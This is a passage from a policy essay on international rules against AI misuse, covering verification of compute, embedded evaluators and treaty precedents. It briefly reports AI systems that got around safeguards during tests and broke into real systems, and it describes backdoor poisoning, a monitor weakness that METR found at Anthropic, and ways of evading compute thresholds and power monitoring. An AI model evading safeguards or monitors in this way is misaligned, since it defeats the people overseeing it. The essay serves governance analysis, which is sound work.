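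Real providers don't fail independently, so the figure of 0.35 is only an illustration. If all ten relied on the same filter with the same flaw, they would hold or fail together, and the chance that all ten held would be 0.9. Attackers lower that chance, because they look for the least protected provider and may stop once they have found it. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten fails each year, so each provider can still have a 0.9 chance of holding, but the chance that all ten hold is zero. If each provider has a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

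One provider's failure can also make another failure more likely. If developers judge a release by comparing it with the models already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

Critics can reply that the calculation treats every failure as total and permanent. The provider of a hosted service can block a jailbreak after learning of it. Providers' models also differ in ability, and if the best-protected company is several months ahead, defenders can use those months to fix flaws.

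Events in 2026 support both sides. In April, after Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objected that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. That claim looked doubtful by June, when the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reports that the order amounted to a worldwide ban on two of Anthropic's models and came within about a day of Amazon researchers reportedly finding a jailbreak.

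So one government can act quickly, and with worldwide effect, against a company on its own territory. But the order had no force in Beijing. By early September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which in Anthropic's tests built a complete browser attack almost as often as Mythos Preview. National action could delay the spread of this ability by a few months but not prevent it.

### Competition and the cost of safeguards

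Suppose a safeguard costs a company c and prevents harm worth D, and the company itself would bear a share s of that harm. The company gains from the safeguard only if sD is greater than c. Society as a whole gains whenever D is greater than c. Companies will therefore neglect a worthwhile safeguard when

sD < c < D

For example, a filter might cost a company $10 million a year and prevent $60 million of fraud. If a tenth of that loss would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers, the filter saves it only $6 million. Competition further weakens the company's incentive to use the filter, because users who dislike refusals can move to a rival, which adds to the filter's cost.

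A government can correct this at home by making companies pay for more of the harm, which raises s. Aguirre wants liability for AI companies and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. But governments face the same problem as companies if most victims live abroad, because the developer's government bears much of the cost of strict rules and gets only part of the benefit. Supporters of international rules conclude that governments should bind one another.

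Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, disputes the premise that companies have no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the UN Security Council in September. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so. He is right that companies make these decisions themselves. But a company that can be careful may still choose not to be, and Bengio himself wants governments to license frontier AI.

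Whether states would keep an agreement depends on what they expect to gain by racing. Two simple games illustrate this. The numbers rank the outcomes for one state, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In the trust dilemma, a state does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. An agreement can then succeed by giving each side confidence that the other will hold back, without having to change what either wants.

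The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the pessimistic view that states will race to develop AI even if they think catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, by the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), argues instead that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Much depends on whether one side can win outright. An article in Lawfare argues that AI differs from the space race because it has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which would make one side the clear winner. If so, states have less reason to race than the pessimistic view assumes.

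These games model a race to build more powerful models. Most safeguards against misuse would require companies to give up much less than slowing that race would. Anthropic's redesigned filters refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so a government that required similar filters would hardly slow its companies down. Under-investment in such filters should therefore be easier to fix than a race towards superhuman AI. Limits on publishing weights would be a greater burden for companies such as Z.ai, which have built their business around open models.

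### Incident data is worth more when shared

Each victim of an attack usually sees only a small part of it. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 targeted about 30 organisations. If they had been spread evenly over ten countries, each government would have had three cases, perhaps too few to recognise a campaign. A combined record would show the pattern much sooner. But companies have reasons not to report attacks, since a report can embarrass them or help their competitors. Supporters of international rules conclude that states should agree on what companies must report and then share the reports.

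Existing laws define incidents differently. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that a failure with no physical damage might not be reportable under the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its infrastructure, which presumably covers stolen weights. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable in its own right only if it leads to death or injury. Two regulators could therefore count the same theft differently, so adding up their figures would be misleading.

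The objection to sharing incident reports is that they can help attackers. A report may describe an unfixed flaw or reveal how the victim detected the intrusion. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so the American government would be unlikely to want to share the details with the Chinese government.

This is a good reason for caution, but it is mainly an argument against sharing everything with everyone. States can agree on definitions worldwide and exchange sensitive details only with governments they trust. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, similarly recommends secure channels for governments to share appropriate information about models' capabilities and risks. None of this requires a treaty with inspectors, and the FBI published the internet addresses behind the ARTEX attacks without one.

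### One set of rules for developers

A developer usually sells the same model in many countries, but the rules it faces differ in ways that have little to do with local conditions. For example, the EU and California set different thresholds for training computation, and California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented. If duplicate paperwork takes time from staff who could be improving safeguards, common rules would save money and improve safety.

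One objection is that companies can already follow the strictest national rules everywhere, as they often do with product standards. Common rules might also be weaker than the best national ones, because every government has to accept them. Companies that lobby for a single set of rules may mostly want lenient ones.

This is the weakest of the five arguments as a case for preventing misuse. It gives developers a reason to prefer international rules but doesn't show that the rules would reduce fraud or hacking. At most it supports shared testing methods and reporting forms, which a standards body could write. But without those shared methods, governments would struggle to set the common minimum that the weakest-link argument calls for.

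### Which attacks the arguments fit best

The arguments for international rules apply most strongly to the release or theft of model weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and attackers in any country can use them. The people at risk may have had no say in how the developer tested or guarded the model. A common rule could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, and to warn other governments if it crosses an agreed danger level. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, which shows that a delay before release is practical, although this one was short.

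Rules against stealing model weights should be easier to negotiate than rules on publishing them, since no developer wants its weights stolen and few governments would openly defend the thief. A minimum standard for storing the most dangerous models would protect other countries as well as the owner. But the most capable thieves probably work for governments, and a government can sign an agreement not to steal weights while still planning to steal them.

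International rules matter much less for prompt injection. The company that runs Maya's email assistant can limit what the assistant may send, wherever the attacker lives. Her government can hold the company responsible for taking reasonable precautions. Shared tests would help buyers compare products, but a treaty would add little.

Jailbreaks are a partial exception at the same stage. A hosted service can improve its own filters, but somebody who wants help with a weapon can move to another provider, so the weakest-link argument applies. The argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where one successful attack could kill many people, and very weak for scam letters, which almost any model can write.

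Data poisoning lies in between, because the poison may come from abroad but the developer can filter its data without foreign help. The case for international rules is strongest for imported models. A hospital in Kenya that downloads a Chinese or American model can't examine the training data, and neither can the Kenyan government. An international rule requiring developers to document where their data came from and how they checked for backdoors would help both, although it couldn't prove that the model was clean.

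### The Call for Control

Most recent proposals address a different danger, that AI systems might act against the wishes of the people who run them. In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms makers, telling a news agency that governments would have intervened if three leaders of military companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

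On September 21, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

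The leaders want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get expert help. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

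The word "misuse" never appears in the text. It describes incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI systems got around safeguards during tests and broke into real systems. Several of the proposals would still help against malicious actors. Testing whether a model can break into a network, for example, is useful whether the danger comes from the model itself or from a criminal who downloads it. But tests of whether a model follows instructions would miss the danger that a perfectly obedient model will also obey a criminal.

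The list of signatories is also a problem for the weakest-link argument, because the countries that had signed by September 22 host few of the companies whose models most worry them. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by that date (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### Proposals at the Security Council

On September 23, Bengio and three company leaders briefed the Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals, which can be sorted by the danger they address:

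| Speaker | Mainly about misuse | Mainly about loss of control | Useful for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | Named "catastrophic misuse" as one of three major threats | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition of incidents and shared reporting |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities and threats | No system without strong evidence that people can keep it safe | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
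| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Tests for loss of control | Ways to verify commitments, and notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Wider use of open-source tools, to spread capabilities and control | – | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an agent did |

(Bengio's third threat was the concentration of power.)

Amodei's ban on using AI for biological weapons is the narrowest of these proposals, and he presented it as something all countries could support. It would also add the least to existing law if states adopted it literally, since the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already cover such weapons, whatever tools people use to make them. But a company that unknowingly helps a terrorist through its model has probably broken neither, so a useful ban would require states to make developers test whether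 their models can help make these weapons and guard that ability against misuse.

International rules could reasonably cover chemical weapons too. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an experiment in which researchers used AI to find 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. Chemical and biological agents are both much harder to make than to find on a computer, so this difficulty isn't a reason to cover only biological weapons.

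A year earlier, in September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had made a broader proposal. It warned of engineered pandemics, disinformation and threats to security, as well as loss of human control. Its signatories wanted governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026 (Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*). They thought an agreement needed prohibitions, verification and an independent body to oversee it (Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*), but they left governments to decide what to prohibit. With less than a month left before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

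### China's position

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged countries to promote open-source models (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). The United States rejected new global governance at the same meeting.

Fu objected to rival blocs, but China doesn't reject international institutions for AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and its commerce ministry has said it is willing to discuss AI risks with Washington. Agreeing on the rules themselves is harder, because the weakest-link argument is strongest for published weights, which China wants to promote. Delangue also favours open models and told the Council that the biggest risk is an imbalance of power, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the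 rest. A rule that only restricted publication would not address that concern. China might find it easier to accept common tests before release, or a short delay for the most dangerous abilities.

### Guterres, Burnham and the lawyers

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could cover misuse, though in September Guterres had emphasised "responsible pacing" and the danger of killer robots. He leaves office at the end of December, before the deadline. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

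The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a more concrete opportunity, because Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is mainly about human control of AI, but disclosure and independent checks would also help against misuse, provided that the checks cover what a malicious user could do. Burnham can at least put the proposal to the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, since both belong to the G20. Britain has also begun to work on AI security and international governance with Norway, a founder of the Call for Control, under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*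 (2026).

Some supporters cite older treaties as evidence that agreement is possible. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that states have learned to govern. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate when they fear the same thing. It is less useful as a guide to how AI should be regulated, because a nuclear programme needs large facilities and a model can fit on a portable drive.

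Legal scholars Koh and Walton (2026) also argue, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, that the company leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) were more cautious. They compared a regime to stop dangerous AI from spreading, a regime based on verification, and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. They also found that many policies would be useful under all three, so governments can start before they settle on a final design.

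Martin and Kelly aim their proposals at the race between states more than at misuse. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a state in the trust dilemma wouldn't have to trust without evidence that its rival was showing restraint.

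## Whether international rules could be verified and enforced

An international agreement on AI misuse would have to control both developers and attackers. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, and they do so in data centers that use as much electricity as a town, which inspectors can visit. Attackers are much more numerous and need only a computer and either an account with an AI service or a downloaded model, so investigators would have to find them before enforcing any rules.

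### The parties and their duties

States sign treaties, so a misuse agreement would reach companies through national law. China would have to make Z.ai test its models, and the United States would have to do the same with Anthropic. Each government would want to know whether the other was enforcing its rules. Research on this problem is weak. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing AI agreements but leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

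A misuse agreement might contain six duties:

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | How a party could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Inspections of storage and access logs, staff interviews, simulated break-ins | Show inspectors a well-guarded copy and keep another elsewhere |
| Testing before release | Test results, with proof that the tested model is the released one | Test a weaker version, or use the model privately and never release it |
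| Keeping safeguards on hosted models | Outsiders' test queries, records of what the filters blocked | Recognise the testers and give them a safer version |
| Screening customers | Samples of customer records, trial applications under invented identities | Sell through resellers who ask few questions |
| Reporting incidents | Comparison with reports from victims, other providers and whistleblowers | Avoid investigating, or classify a serious incident as minor |
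| Prosecuting offenders | Court records, replies to other countries' requests for evidence | Open a case and let it stall |

Safeguards on hosted models are the easiest to check from outside, since anyone with an account can send test requests and count the refusals. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest provider might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company or government uses only in private.

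Securing weights is much harder to verify. An inspector can confirm that one copy is well guarded but can't confirm that there are no others. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that even a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to its rivals.

Incident reports have a different problem, because a country that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or hidden them. Inspectors would need other countries' records to tell which.

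### Why a data centre is easier to observe than a copy

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a few chips are enough to run it. The training site therefore needs far more electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how visible sites of different sizes are, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip:

| Size (equivalent H100 chips) | Power | Appearance from outside |
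|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. They conclude that a determined state might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

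Sales records help to identify who owns advanced AI chips. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, still enough for several large training runs.

Most misuse happens at a far smaller scale than the bottom row of the table. To an outside observer, an attacker running an open-weight model on a private machine looks like somebody playing a video game. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because monitoring smaller activities would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

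This limit affects training too. They estimate that inspectors could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of their largest models' training data. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a developer used roughly the data it declared and still miss a backdoor. Removing a model's safeguards is also far too small a task for such monitoring to detect.

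### How falling costs weaken compute thresholds

Many laws and proposals use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run triggers duties or a ban. The number is attractive because inspectors can estimate it from the chips, the electricity and the time. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability is C today and falls by a factor of r each year, it drops below a threshold T after

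log(C/T) / log(r) years

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, someone could reach it with fewer than 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in about two years at the slow rate or about seven months at the fast rate.

Lowering the threshold would give governments many more data centres to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Experts also disagree about where to set thresholds. The limits in the four proposals that cap total training computation range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

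Developers can also stay under a threshold deliberately, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways to do so. A company could train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. It could also divide one training run among several cloud providers. In theory, a developer could have presented the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs.

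Developers can also get around thresholds on training computation by using more computation at inference, when the model runs. Some models give better answers when they run for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with extra computation at inference. None of the threshold rules it reviews imposes obligations on inference.

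A threshold is still an easy way to decide which developers must test their models. However, falling below it is poor evidence that a model is safe, and the threshold needs frequent revision. The EU can update its threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act contains no automatic formula for doing so.

### Six ways to check, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims: the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, they pass the agreed tests, the known data centres did nothing else, and there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of limited use if nobody can find the hidden ones.

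One proposal lists six sources of evidence that could back one another up: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three could start with little preparation, but how well they would work is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

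A recent test of the sensors was encouraging. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering queries, with no examples of the chip training a model, and raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. When Kimpson hid short bursts of training among the declared queries, the program detected all 188, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

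That is better than earlier methods that learned from examples of forbidden work. According to Kimpson, one of them usually recognised training with 98% accuracy, but it detected only 43% of training disguised in a way its examples didn't include.

The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's own chips. In the experiment, the part of the recording used to set the alarm level was 340 five-second segments long. Adding 18 segments of training, or a minute and a half, made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any sign of a problem. A standard check with undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the failure. The experiment also used a very small model on one chip, and the simulated cheat didn't adapt to the monitor.

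Even perfect monitoring of a chip's electrical current would be of limited use against misuse. The current can reveal that a chip is training when its owner said it was answering queries, but not whether those queries are about a hospital's schedules or its passwords.

| Method | What it can check | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How much computing a customer rents from one provider | In use for commercial purposes |
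| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Remote video inspection | Whether declared chips are where their owner says | Fairly established |
| Power sensors on chips | Hidden training at a declared site | Laboratory experiments |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared data and code | Needs research |
| Meters or locks inside chips | The amount and kind of computation | Needs research; no working prototype of a secure version |

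The entry on video comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which rates the method's effectiveness as medium. Most of the other ratings follow Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Secure metering inside chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

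Governments need not wait for all of this technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for what is missing. Such inspections would be politically difficult, because they would bring inspectors from a rival state close to some of the most valuable files in the world.

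### Protecting secrets from the inspectors

An inspection that leaked a model's weights would cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent. One solution is to automate the inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can confirm facts about the chip's work, such as the total computation used, without revealing the model. According to Ansari, the designers accept that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty. Ansari suggests a lower standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which tampering is possible but leaves traces.

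The other answer is to restrict the inspectors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its nuclear inspectors only to agreed points within a site, and the host state can reject individual inspectors and accompany the others. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. An AI company could similarly keep all the evidence on its own machines and bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a year.

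AI companies have begun to let outside researchers inspect their systems. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR found several unknown weaknesses, including one setting that caused Anthropic to misclassify its agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first assessment of its kind. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved.

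In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators would keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.

The first large programme of embedded assessments is narrower than what was promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work at the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)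 reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These pilots fall far short of treaty inspections. The company picks the evaluators and sets the limits, and the work so far mostly concerns whether models behave as intended, not whether criminals can steal or abuse them. Charnock and colleagues think the same approach could extend to the protection of weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. For an agreement between states, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*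 (2026) instead suggests full-time auditors who work for the verification authority, an arrangement nobody has tried.

### After a breach: the record of five precedents

Detecting a violation achieves little unless somebody responds. The IAEA mostly refers apparent violations to states, primarily through the UN Security Council. If an AI agreement copied this, the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, could each veto the Council's response. Older regimes offer other models, each suited to a different part of the AI life cycle.

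| Precedent | Feature that matters | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors count scarce material | Training stage: large runs need scarce chips |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors visit ordinary industry | Deployment stage: companies that store and release models for mostly legitimate uses |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A ban without verification | Inference stage, on private machines |
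| Budapest Convention | Police forces share evidence | Inference stage, after an attack |
| Financial Action Task Force | Peer review backed by market pressure | Deployment and inference stages: hosting companies that screen customers |

Nuclear inspectors have done best with declared material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, an amount its staff can weigh and seal. In 1992 they found through measurements that North Korea's declaration was false. But they couldn't make the country comply, and it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, largely because they were checking the sites Iraq had declared. They could miss hidden data centres in the same way, and a stolen model is worse than stolen plutonium in one respect, because the thief can copy it.

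The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that companies with legitimate business can accept inspections. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. But international investigators found that Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on people. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but apparently none ever has.

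The Biological Weapons Convention has the worst record of cheating. The Soviet Union helped create it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Most members probably comply, but nobody can prove it. A ban on running dangerous models in private would have the same problem, because a small weapons laboratory is hard to tell apart from a harmless one, and a private computer running a dangerous model is even harder to tell apart from any other computer.

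The Budapest Convention helps police get evidence from other countries, and its contacts are available around the clock to have data preserved. Getting that data handed over takes longer, typically six to 24 months according to a 2014 review by the convention's own committee. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's test network, so police can use this cooperation to help punish those behind an AI-assisted attack but will rarely be able to interrupt it.

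The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has no treaty or police force. Governments assess one another, and the FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks and investors then become wary of those countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being put on one of these lists, the "grey list", reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan convicted the militant leader Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism in 2020, while it was on the grey list.

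By 2022, 76% of the countries assessed had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but the FATF found that these worked much less well in practice. The UN estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. Countries can pass the right laws to get off a list and then enforce them weakly.

For hosted models, the most useful precedent is probably the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' controls against money laundering. Reviewers could similarly grade how well a country makes its AI companies screen customers, report incidents and protect model weights, and cloud providers could be more careful with customers from countries with poor grades. The reviews wouldn't require giving a rival country's inspectors the weights. But a government would need good evidence before publicly grading another, and the largest economies would be the hardest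 to punish.

### Non-members and safe havens

Some states will stay outside any agreement. Members have the most leverage over a non-member that wants to train its own frontier model, because a few companies control the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect new chips to be much easier to control than those already sold. Barnett thinks members could perhaps handle a few holdouts with diplomacy, sanctions or military threats, but not if those states already had enough untracked chips.

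This leverage will shrink if China builds its own supply chain. It also doesn't work against a non-member that only wants to run a model someone else has published.

A state that shelters attackers may not need advanced chips of its own. Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil in January 2022 at the request of the United States, showing that it could act when it wanted to. Cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and other countries have since mostly worked around the Russian authorities. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized the servers and websites of another gang, LockBit. American prosecutors later charged a man with running LockBit, but he was living in Russia, where they could not have him arrested.

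Seizures of this kind are less effective against AI misuse when the attacker runs an open model at home, since there may be no rented server to seize. Police can still freeze stolen money, arrest suspects who travel and press hosted services to close accounts. North Korea is a harder case because the government itself is responsible for the thefts. The FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, but these did not prevent the Binance theft, which the FBI blames on North Korean hackers.

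## The case against international rules, and the alternatives

Opponents of international AI rules argue that states would write the rules too slowly, define misuse too broadly, or hurt people who have done nothing wrong. They rarely deny that criminals misuse AI. Verifying compliance is also a serious difficulty, but most of these objections would remain even if inspectors could check everything.

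### Sovereignty and the American refusal

The most important opponent of international rules is the United States, home to most of the leading developers. On September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure, ABC News reported. In the official text, quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

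Kratsios had already stated this policy in February, when he objected to putting AI under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, instead offered other countries partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

A serious argument against international rules is that bad ones are hard to change. A national government can repeal a bad rule, and voters can replace a government that won't. The United States could withdraw from a bad treaty, but changing it would require the agreement of other governments, some of them rivals. The country with the leading companies would also bear most of the restrictions. The Trump administration expects to get much of what it wants without negotiating. According to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action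 Plan*, a government website, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards.

Russia has a similar position. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). But Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

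When the United States first raised the sovereignty objection at the Security Council a year earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied that regulation stays with sovereign states and that the UN only gives them a place to cooperate (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). That answers the fear of a world regulator, but a state that ratifies a treaty still gives up some freedom to change its policy, which is the purpose of a treaty. A better reply is that countries also lose control without a treaty. The US government had no say in whether Z.ai published GLM-5.3, even though the release affects Americans.

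American opposition to international rules is also narrower than the speeches suggest. The Center on International Cooperation describes a limited US–China deal on AI incidents, so the administration will accept some agreements if they are small and it chooses the partner. For now, its refusal matters more than the quality of its argument, because a treaty without the United States would not directly bind how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google develop their models.

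### Treaties take years

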